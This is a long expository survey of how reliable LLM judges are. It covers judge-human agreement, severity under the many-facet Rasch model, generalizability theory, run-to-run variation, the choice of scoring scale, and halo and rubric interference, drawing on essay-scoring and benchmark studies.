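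Random error alone can't explain this. If judges and people measured the same quality with independent errors, the judge–human correlation would be close to $\sqrt{r_{JJ}\,r_{HH}}$, where $r_{JJ}$ and $r_{HH}$ are the correlations among judges and among people. This gives 0.36 for both linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, and 0.50 for task quality. The actual correlations are 58%, 67% and 83% of those values, respectively. The judges seem to share a view of quality that only partly overlaps with the human one, even on the checkable criterion.

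Mukherjee and colleagues describe this with angles. A judge's scores on one criterion form a vector with one coordinate for each item. After subtracting the judge's average from each coordinate, the Pearson correlation between two judges is exactly the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos\theta = r$$

A correlation of 1 corresponds to an angle of 0°, 0.5 to 60°, and 0 to 90°. Doubling all of a judge's deviations lengthens its vector without turning it, so rescaling can't fix a different ranking. The correlation is the cosine of the angle, and its square is the share of variation in one set of scores that the other explains with a straight line. On task quality, a typical judge's scores explain 17% of the variation in one person's scores (0.418²), and another person's scores explain only 22%.

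To compare angles fairly, they held out one grader and measured both that grader and each judge against the mean of the other two.

| Criterion | Judges' average angle | Held-out human's angle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 64.4° | 11.0° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 63.8° | 9.3° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 56.4° | 4.3° |

For a single criterion, the angle is another way to write the correlation, so this table isn't independent evidence, but it does confirm that the gap remains in a matched comparison. On task quality, the best judge, at 55.3°, was slightly closer to the reference than the held-out human was. No judge was closer than the human on the other two criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that training widened the range of a judge's scores but hardly changed the angle. Averaging the five judges closed the gap only on task quality.

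Their second dataset has 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, scored by 14 untrained judges on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human scores and 0.18 with each other. The correlation with human scores looks much worse, but it may partly reflect noise in those scores. The released data don't identify the graders, so nobody can compute a matched human baseline from them.

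### Safety criteria and languages

Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated each English response into five languages and had the same judges score every version. If people would give the original and its translation the same verdict, a judge that scores them differently must be wrong about at least one. The study therefore shows where a judge is too unstable to match people consistently, but it can't show which judge is right because it had no human scores.

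Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on whether advice responses explained themselves were very consistent across languages, with an alpha of 0.97. On responses to requests involving overt harm, its alpha for the same criterion was 0.20. Gemma-3-27B was perfectly consistent about helpfulness on the overt-harm items but had an alpha of 0.02 on cultural sensitivity. Some of the differences in verdicts between languages may be reasonable, because the translations came from Google Translate, which could have weakened a warning or made a sentence unclear.

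Gemini-2.5-Flash marked a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of this judge's verdicts and found it better at recognizing appropriate content than at detecting omissions.

Agreement between the judges followed a similar pattern in all six languages. On the overt harm items, alpha was between 0.89 and 0.93 for refusal but never above 0.03 for cultural sensitivity. Alpha for safety ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French on these items, and was slightly below zero in every language on the advice items. Since the judges gave conflicting verdicts on the same responses, they can't all have closely matched any single human reference.

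Results also differ by language in Mukherjee and colleagues' data. Judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other than with people's scores in all eight languages, by margins ranging from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. With only 60 to 300 answers in each language, these figures are too imprecise to rank the languages.

### Does it matter whether a criterion can be checked?

A natural explanation is that judges agree with people on criteria with a checkable answer and agree less on matters of taste. This fits the closer agreement on task quality than on linguistic acceptability, and on refusal, which is visible in the text, than on cultural sensitivity. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, agreement was also closer on task quality than on the other criteria in each of the three subject areas. The judge–human correlation was 85% to 92% of the human–human correlation on task quality,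 and 49% to 66% on the other criteria.

But task quality is the only checkable criterion in that study, so some other difference between it and the other criteria could explain the result. The hallucination criterion also fits awkwardly in the "subjective" group, because whether an answer contains unsupported claims is largely a factual question. Yet the graders' correlation on it was only 0.364. They may have lacked the time or knowledge to check the claims, and a checkable criterion doesn't help much if the people who provide the reference scores don't check it.

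Mukherjee and colleagues tried to predict the judges' performance from the human scores alone, using a measure of how many independent patterns those scores contain. Across nine combinations of criterion and subject area, this measure had a correlation of 0.68 with the judge–human angle. Among the six combinations they class as subjective, the correlation was −0.03. The measure therefore distinguished task quality from the other criteria but didn't predict which subjective criteria the judges would score less accurately.

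The commit message results show the opposite pattern. GPT-4 trailed the held-out human by 0.24 on "what" and only 0.03 on "why", even though a grader can check what changed against the code, and the reason for a change often isn't there. The newer models don't clearly repeat this pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 has the larger gap on "why", and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each have nearly equal gaps on the two criteria.

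Calderon and colleagues found that most models passed on coherence and relevance in SummEval but failed on fluency and consistency. Consistency, or whether a summary is faithful to its source, is arguably the easiest of the four to check. The failures may be partly due to unbalanced scores, which Calderon and colleagues found distort other results on this dataset.

LLM judges can fail even when human graders agree closely with each other. On a dataset called Loneliness, Omar and colleagues report a human alpha of 0.90, but no judge passed, and replacing one human score with the best judge's lowered alpha to 0.61. On restaurant reviews, where human alpha was 0.72, every judge passed. On moral judgments about everyday conflicts, human alpha was only 0.38, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.45.

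The same judge can give different results on the same criterion when the material changes, so the criterion alone is not enough to describe how closely a judge matches human graders. GPT-4-turbo's matched gap was larger for content adequacy than for conciseness on Java summaries (0.26 against 0.11), but smaller on Python summaries (0.12 against 0.22).

Differences in what the judge and the graders look for may matter more. When Mukherjee and colleagues read individual health answers, they found that the models rewarded medical completeness, while people cared about whether the patient could afford the treatment, how vulnerable the patient was within the health system and whether the answer offered reassurance. A reader could check an answer for each of these, but the rubric defines completeness only as "sufficient detail" without verbosity.

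## Severity, use of the scale and variation between runs

Two judges can read a rubric in the same way and still score the same answer differently. One may be stricter, use less of the scale, or give a different score each time it runs. Researchers who study exam marking have long measured these differences in human examiners, mainly with the many-facet Rasch model and generalizability theory. Both methods also work on LLM judges.

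### The many-facet Rasch model

This model separates a judge's severity from the quality of what it scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fitted the following version to essay scores:

$$\log\frac{P_{ndjrk}}{P_{ndjr(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_d - \alpha_j - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

The left side compares two neighbouring scores. It is the log of the odds that judge $j$, on run $r$, gives item $n$ the score $k$ on criterion $d$ and not the score just below it. The right side has five terms:

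- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the item. Higher quality raises the odds of the higher score.
- $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of the criterion. High scores are rarer on a difficult criterion, whatever the item.
- $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the judge.
- $\rho_r$ is a shift that affects every judge on the same run, and is usually tiny.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold between the two scores. Judges may move easily from 2 to 3 but hardly ever from 4 to 5.

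All five terms are in the same unit, the logit, so they can be added and subtracted. Suppose everything except severity adds up to 1. A judge with zero severity then has odds of $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, of choosing the higher of the two scores, which is a 73% chance. For a judge with a severity of 2 scoring the same item, the odds are $e^{-1}$ and the chance is 27%.

The model also needs a zero point for severity. Sunkavalli set the severity of the human scores to zero, so a positive value means a judge is stricter than the humans.

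A single severity value can't describe a judge that is strict with good essays and lenient with weak ones. The model also assumes that a judge's scores on different criteria are independent after accounting for quality and severity. Sunkavalli's data violated this assumption. A fit statistic that should be near 1 was between 0.11 and 0.78, a sign that each judge's scores on the five criteria moved together. Sunkavalli therefore treated the model as a summary and checked it against plain averages, which put the judges in the same order.

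### An audit of 12 judges

Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any data. Twelve LLM judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba then scored 2,377 student essays:

- 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. Its five criteria run from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total of 0 to 1,000. The human scores come from websites that mark practice essays, and nothing identifies the markers.
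- 1,400 were English essays from four tasks in ASAP, a public dataset from 2012. Two trained people had scored each essay independently.

Each judge scored every essay three times with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). The judges returned only scores, without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only the Portuguese essays, because its provider restricted access partway through the study.

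The table shows the results on the Portuguese essays. The last column is the root mean squared error, a typical distance from the human score that gives large errors more weight.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Pearson $r$ | Weighted kappa | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 165 |
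| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 170 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 186 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 210 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 |

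The most lenient and most severe judges are 219 points apart, yet every judge's correlation with human scores is between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, 0.53, but differ by 149 points on the average essay. On the Rasch scale, the judges span 2.72 logits, from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This means that, for the same essay and criterion, the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 15 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B as for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

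How strict each judge is remains less certain than how much the judges differ. If the websites' markers were generous, every judge would look stricter than it is, but the differences between judges would stay the same. Noise in the website scores probably also lowers all the judges' correlations with them. On the English essays, the best judges' correlations with one trained rater were 0.51 to 0.69, not far below the 0.62 to 0.77 between the two raters.

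Those trained raters differed far less in severity than the judges did. On each English task, the two raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of 11 judges will usually be further apart than two people. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still about 8 to 15 times as large. Each human figure comes from one pair of raters, so the ratios are rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large on all four tasks.

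A judge's severity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but on the English ones it scored below the trained raters by 19% of the score range. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the fourth strictest judge in Portuguese but the strictest in English, where it scored below the raters by 31% of the range. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the order of the judges (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56). When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five criterion scores on the same Portuguese essays, some judges became stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A judge's severity on one rubric may therefore not carry over to another.

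### When severity depends on quality

The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This looks like severe compression of the scale, in which a judge avoids both ends.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the judges didn't compress the scale. The essays with the highest human scores include some that got a generous marker or a lucky score, so a second score for these essays will tend to be lower, whoever gives it. This effect, called regression to the mean, also makes weak essays look overrated.

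The English essays allow a fairer check because each has two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors did not affect the grouping. Compression clearly remained on two of the four tasks, where all 11 judges became stricter as quality rose. It was absent on the third task and reversed on the fourth, a long narrative. The Portuguese figures therefore overstate compression. Where it occurs, adding a constant to a judge's scores will not correct them, because the strongest essays need a larger correction than the weakest.

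### Judge rankings and version changes

Severity lowers weighted kappa, so it might also distort the choice of judge. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by weighted kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of only 0.029, and differences up to 0.107 could be due to chance. The result is null, but the test was weak. It could not have detected a difference of 0.10, which would matter in practice because the judges' kappas only range from 0.18 to 0.38.

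Replacing a judge with a newer version had much clearer effects. All five changes in the table shifted the average score by more than chance could explain.

| Version change | Change in average score | 90% interval for change in weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
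| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to 0.030 |

The changes go in different directions, even within the Claude Sonnet family. A developer who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-project would see scores fall by 133 points even though the essays hadn't changed.

Weighted kappa clearly changed between versions in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change severity but not kappa. Kappa rose when the new version's average was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25 while correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so correlation alone would not have shown the drop in agreement. All the judges ran on one hosting service, so the study can't separate changes in the models from changes in how the service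 ran them.

### Dividing up the variance

The Rasch model estimates how severe each judge is. Generalizability theory answers a planning question: how much would a score change if a different judge had given it, or the same judge on another run? For items that several judges score repeatedly, it writes each score as a sum:

$$X_{ijr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{ij} + \nu_{r(ij)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_i$ the effect of the item and $\nu_j$ the judge's severity. The interaction $\nu_{ij}$ is how much higher or lower a judge tends to score a particular item than the item's effect and the judge's severity would predict. The last term is what changes when the same judge scores the same item again. The variances of these effects add up to the total variance of the scores.

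Sunkavalli's estimates for the Portuguese essays are below. "Prompt" here means the exam question that the student answered.

| Source | Variance | Share of total | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay and prompt | 14,552 | 60.2% | Differences between essays that the judges see in common |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | Some judges are stricter than others |
| Judge by prompt | 245 | 1.0% | Severity changes with the exam question |
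| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | Judges disagree about which essays are better |
| Replication | 1,877 | 7.8% | The same judge's score changes between runs |

*Dependability* is the share of variance that comes from the essays when a score is the average of $n_j$ judges, each run $n_r$ times:

$$\Phi = \frac{14{,}552}{14{,}552 + \dfrac{4{,}048 + 245 + 3{,}471}{n_j} + \dfrac{1{,}877}{n_j\, n_r}}$$

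The three judge variances add up to 7,764. With one judge run once, dependability is

$$\Phi = \frac{14{,}552}{14{,}552 + 7{,}764 + 1{,}877} \approx 0.60$$

Running that judge five times divides only the last term by five, and dependability rises to 0.64. Even with an unlimited number of runs it would never exceed 0.65. Five different judges run once each cost the same number of calls, but they divide all the error terms by five:

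$$\Phi = \frac{14{,}552}{14{,}552 + 1{,}553 + 375} \approx 0.88$$

The standard error is about 98 exam points for one judge run once, 90 for one judge run five times and 44 for five judges.

These figures apply when the score itself matters, as with a pass mark. If the only goal is to rank essays and the same judges score all of them, severity affects every essay equally and the 4,048 drops out. The three results are then 0.72, 0.78 and 0.93. In a tutorial on the method, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) reserves the name *generalizability coefficient* for this version. It is always higher, so anyone reporting a coefficient needs to say which version it is.

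Kishore also treats the wording of the judge's instructions as a source of error. The tutorial uses simulated scores for 120 short texts, with three models, four wordings of the same rubric and five runs. Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same model and wording was at least 0.91. The generalizability coefficient for a single score was only 0.74, because it also reflects differences between models and wordings, which alpha between runs doesn't measure. Using five runs raised the coefficient to 0.78, while using two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88 with only four calls. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how large these effects are in real judges.

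The generalizability coefficient also depends on whether the study's judges are treated as the only ones that will ever be used. If they are, their disagreements about items count as part of what the panel measures. With four wordings and three models, this assumption raises Kishore's coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure is valid only for claims about those three models.

### Consistency is not accuracy

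High dependability means that another set of similar judges would give nearly the same scores, but those scores could still be wrong. If all the judges overrate long essays, that shared error counts as real variation between essays and raises dependability.

Kishore built this flaw into the simulated scores. On a 0-to-5 scale, the models' scores rose by 0.23 points more than the human raters' scores for each standard deviation of length. The average of the models' scores still had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The problem appeared only in a separate test of whether length predicted the difference between model and human scores.

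In Sunkavalli's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent enough between runs that a single run met the usual standard of 0.80, but it had the largest typical error of the 12 judges. On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's typical error with the difference between the two trained raters. The judge's error was smaller than that difference on one task (2.63 against 2.74 points) and larger on the other three, including one where it was almost twice as large.

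Scores of AI outputs show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used judges to rank summarization systems. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with a consensus of three experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving well before the largest panel.

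### What carries over from essays to AI outputs

The methods apply directly to chatbot answers, since an LLM judge scores them in much the same way as essays. But the effect sizes measured on essays don't transfer to other material. Sunkavalli's judges changed in severity even between two sets of essays, so there is no reason to expect the same offsets on medical advice or computer code.

Dependability carries over to other settings even less well because, like correlation, it depends on how much the items vary. Strong models' answers to the same question are often closer in quality than essays by a broad range of students. If the standard deviation between items were half as large and the judges behaved as before, the variance between items would fall by three quarters, to 3,638. Dependability would then drop from 0.60 to 0.27 for one judge and from 0.88 to 0.65 for five.

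Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, uses a related reliability statistic to show the problem. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the items moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. In a test with real verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, the statistic was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the correct answers, so it measured almost nothing about the judge. Zhu also points out that a study with one judge and one prompt can't measure judge variance, because nothing about the judge changes.

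LLM judges can be more or less reliable than people. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) compared two trained human raters with seven models on 120 texts by learners of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and model scores improved reliability. Anand found that LLM judges disagreed less than experts, and much less than crowd workers, about which summarization systems were better.

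### The same judge on another run

Variation between runs was the smallest of the main sources of error in Sunkavalli's study, but it can be much larger for other judges and tasks.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times with identical prompts and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On MT-Bench's comparisons of two answers, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61% of these comparisons.

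Consistency between runs also varied by criterion. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent on fluency. If nearly all the summaries are fluent, this may be partly because alpha is sensitive to lopsided scores.

Individual ratings of chatbot answers also vary between runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

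Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between runs for some judges but not for others. In Sunkavalli's data, the temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of this variance, depending on the judge. The average score moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000, so the judges' severity barely changed.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is thin. Without sampling, accuracy on the factual consistency task was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in the average single run, which is no more than the normal variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. This fits the worked example, where repeated runs helped a little but could not remove the judge's bias.

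Girrbach and colleagues tested a way to get a stable score from a single call. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including each score on the scale. Instead of sampling one score, they averaged all of them, weighted by probability:

$$S = \sum_n n \cdot p(n)$$

A judge's score can be calculated as the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A judge that gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to 8 then returns 7.4 every time. Across a set of benchmarks, this method picked the better of two responses at least as often as ordinary ratings did for most judges, with gains of up to 5 points. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and it failed on Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, because Prometheus didn't follow the required output format.

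A technical fault can hide variation between runs and make judges look almost perfectly consistent. Anand initially found that 99.8% of repeated calls returned exactly the same text, because the service that relayed them was storing replies and sending them again.

### Why more items don't fix a judge's preferences

Benchmarks often use judges to compare AI systems rather than individual answers. A judge's overall severity matters less in these comparisons, because a strict judge lowers every system's score by the same amount. A bigger problem is a judge that scores one particular system higher than other judges do, perhaps because it favours that system's style.

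Anand studied this with 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts), nine judges and three runs, all on a 0-to-5 scale. The error in a system's average score relative to the other systems has variance

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2 / n_r}{n_j}\right)$$

where $s$ stands for system, $i$ for item and $j$ for judge, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between runs. Adding items shrinks the second term but not the first, $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$, which comes from the interaction between system and judge. A judge that favours one system's style will still favour it on the thousandth question. With one judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient therefore can't exceed

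$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

On MT-Bench questions, this ceiling was 0.600 for the full set of nine judges, which included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge. With only the six current models it was 0.798, and on two other benchmarks it was 0.829 and 0.918. The 95% interval for 0.798 runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data don't settle Anand's claim that a single judge can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.8 on MT-Bench. Whatever the estimate, a ceiling exists because it follows from the formula.

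When one of the nine judges was run once on 30 MT-Bench questions, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points out of 5 for the difference to be detectable. With all 80 questions, they still had to differ by 0.54 points.

A better scoring format can raise the ceiling without more judges. When Anand replaced the generic rubric with MT-Bench's prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 for the same judges, systems and questions. Anand made all three changes at once, so it isn't clear which one helped. Asking judges to choose between two answers raised the ceiling to 0.986 in a smaller test with 11 systems, but it introduced a different bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

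### The choice of scale

LLM judges tend to give high scores and to reuse the same few. Girrbach and colleagues had judges separately score the two responses in each pair, one of which GPT-4 had already marked as better. Some judges gave even the worse responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 3 70B scored the better response higher in 50% of pairs, the same in 43% and lower in 7%.

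Moving to a 1-to-10 scale breaks many of these ties, but this only helps if the judge can tell which of the tied outputs is better. Llama 3 70B's ties fell to 27%, with correct orderings rising by 11 points and wrong ones by 4. InternLM2.5 20B's ties fell from 69% to 34%, but correct orderings rose by 17 points and wrong ones by 18, so its broken ties were about as likely to be wrong as right.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* tested how the scale affects agreement between human and model scores. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Unlike Pearson correlation, this measure falls when one side scores consistently higher. Students and models could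 use fractions on every scale, so the study compared ranges of numbers, not how many steps a judge can choose from.

The advantage of the 0–5 scale is small and doesn't hold on every benchmark. Agreement was highest with 0–10 on MT-Bench questions (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5) and with 0–100 on sentence similarity. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so these exceptions are uncertain too. When the researchers repeated the test with two judges at four temperatures, 0–5 came first or tied for first in six of eight cases.

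A judge's scores on two scales are not always interchangeable, even after conversion. In the same study, a judge's scores on the three scales agreed almost perfectly on moral choices (an average of 0.96) but less well on MT-Bench (0.74). Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, reached only 0.48 on MT-Bench.

Unusual ranges cause much bigger problems. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to score the same responses on 13 ranges, changing nothing else in the prompt, and converted the scores to 0–100. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Common scales such as 0–10 and 0–100 generally caused fewer changes than odd ones such as 0.74–1.48.

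The largest shifts came from the judge's preference for certain numbers. On a 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 79% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most frequent score was 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100, so an answer that would have earned full marks seems to have lost a fifth of them. After conversion, more than 80% of the scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale differed by over 10 points from the same judge's scores on a 0–100 scale.

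Judges differ in how well they adapt to an unfamiliar scale. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 94% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Telling the judge when to give the top score helps most on questions with a clear right answer. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to give the top score to any fully correct or excellent response. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of maths scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 65% to 3%. On Arena-Hard's open-ended questions, where "excellent" is a matter of judgment, the share fell only from 97% to 72%.

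## How scoring one criterion changes the score on another

When the judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit scored five criteria in one call, the average correlation between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Some of this correlation probably comes from the essays, since students who argue well often write grammatically too. Some may be *halo*, where a judge's general impression of an essay raises or lowers every score.

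*Rubric interference* occurs when the verdict on one criterion changes because of the other criteria in the same call. It differs from the halo effect, which is a pattern across many items and may persist even when the judge scores each criterion separately, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time. A researcher can detect interference on a single item by scoring it twice with different lists of criteria.

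Interference can also push scores apart. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the judge Qwen3-14B scored an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality in separate calls. When it scored both in one call, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality. The total was 6 both times, so the totals alone would not reveal the change.

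### Why correlated scores don't prove halo

Suppose a judge's accuracy score is the answer's true accuracy plus an error, and its completeness score is the true completeness plus an error. Each quality has variance 1 and each error has variance 0.25. If the true qualities have correlation $\rho$ and the two errors have covariance $c$, the scores have correlation

$$r = \frac{\rho + c}{1.25}$$

Two judges' scores can show the same correlation between criteria, $r = 0.64$, when only one of the judges has halo. The first judge makes unrelated errors on the two criteria ($c = 0$) and scores answers whose qualities correlate at 0.80. The second has halo, making exactly the same error on both criteria ($c = 0.25$), and scores answers whose qualities correlate at 0.55.

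A high correlation with human scores doesn't rule out halo either. In this example, both judges' accuracy scores correlate at 0.89 with true accuracy. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) makes the same point about real judges. It also cites a 2023 finding by Xiao and colleagues that an LLM's scores for one criterion of a summary can correlate better with human scores for a different criterion.

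Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately damaging one quality of a text. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, sorted the criteria of earlier studies into 11 aspects and designed 18 types of change to a text, each aimed at a particular aspect. If a change damages only fluency, a judge that distinguishes the criteria should lower only the fluency score. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time confused criteria. They also had people check the effects of the changes, which matters because bad grammar can also make an argument harder to follow.

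Another approach is to compare the judge with experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely scores on four criteria correlated within each group of scorers. Crowd workers gave nearly the same score on all four. On average, two LLM judges separated the criteria about as sharply as experts did, but they grouped them differently. Comparing only average correlations can therefore hide differences in which criteria judges and experts score alike.

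### Residual halo in the essay audit

Sunkavalli tried to remove the real quality of the essays statistically, using the scores that the many-facet Rasch model predicts. The *residual* is how far the actual score lies from the prediction, in units of the spread that the model expects:

$$z_{njd} = \frac{X_{njd} - E_{njd}}{\sqrt{V_{njd}}}$$

Here $X_{njd}$ is judge $j$'s score for essay $n$ on criterion $d$, $E_{njd}$ is the predicted score and $V_{njd}$ is its predicted variance. *Residual halo* is the correlation between a judge's residuals on two criteria, averaged over all ten pairs. It is high if a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar usually scores it higher than predicted on argument too.

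The method isn't perfect, because the model represents each essay's quality with a single value. If two criteria both depend on language skill, for example, even a flawless judge's residuals on them could be correlated.

On the Portuguese essays, residual halo averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Following a pre-registered plan, Sunkavalli compared this average with the residual halo of trained human raters on two of the English essay tasks. The raters' values were 0.00 to 0.07 on one task and 0.26 on the other, which gave a pooled baseline of 0.148. The judges exceeded the baseline by 0.116, just over the required margin of 0.10, so they appeared to have more halo than trained people.

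But the judges and the people had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the scores for each task. This reversed the result:

| Residual halo | Task 7 | Task 8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, range | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.58 |
| LLM judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
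| The two human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either task. However, the human halo values had risen from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 because a different model was fitted to the same human scores.

A likely reason is that the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores. With only two raters, each rater's general impression makes up about half of that estimate and mostly disappears from the residuals. With 11 LLM judges and two people, the model treats an impression shared by the LLM judges as the essay's quality, while the human raters' impressions remain in the residuals. This would make people look more prone to halo than the LLM judges.

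Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the comparison on the same essays and criteria with a pre-registered plan. Sunkavalli also acknowledges that the second comparison came only after the first result was known, and that it might not have been run if the original hypothesis had clearly failed.

In a later exploratory test of whether separate scoring reduces halo, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Portuguese essays, with one call for each criterion. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

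This is good evidence that scoring the criteria in a joint call makes the scores more correlated, but the test doesn't identify the cause. The judges' general impressions may have had less influence in separate calls, or the scores a judge had already written in a joint reply may have influenced the later ones. The lower correlation also doesn't show that the separate scores were closer to human scores.

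### Four tests for rubric interference

*Mitigating Rubric Interference* starts from a simple requirement. A judge should give the same verdict on a criterion whatever other criteria accompany it. Its four tests keep the answer and the target criterion fixed and change the rest of the list:

- **Expansion** compares the verdict from a separate call with the verdict from a joint call.
- **Subsetting** compares a short list with a longer one that contains it, which shows whether interference builds up as the list grows.
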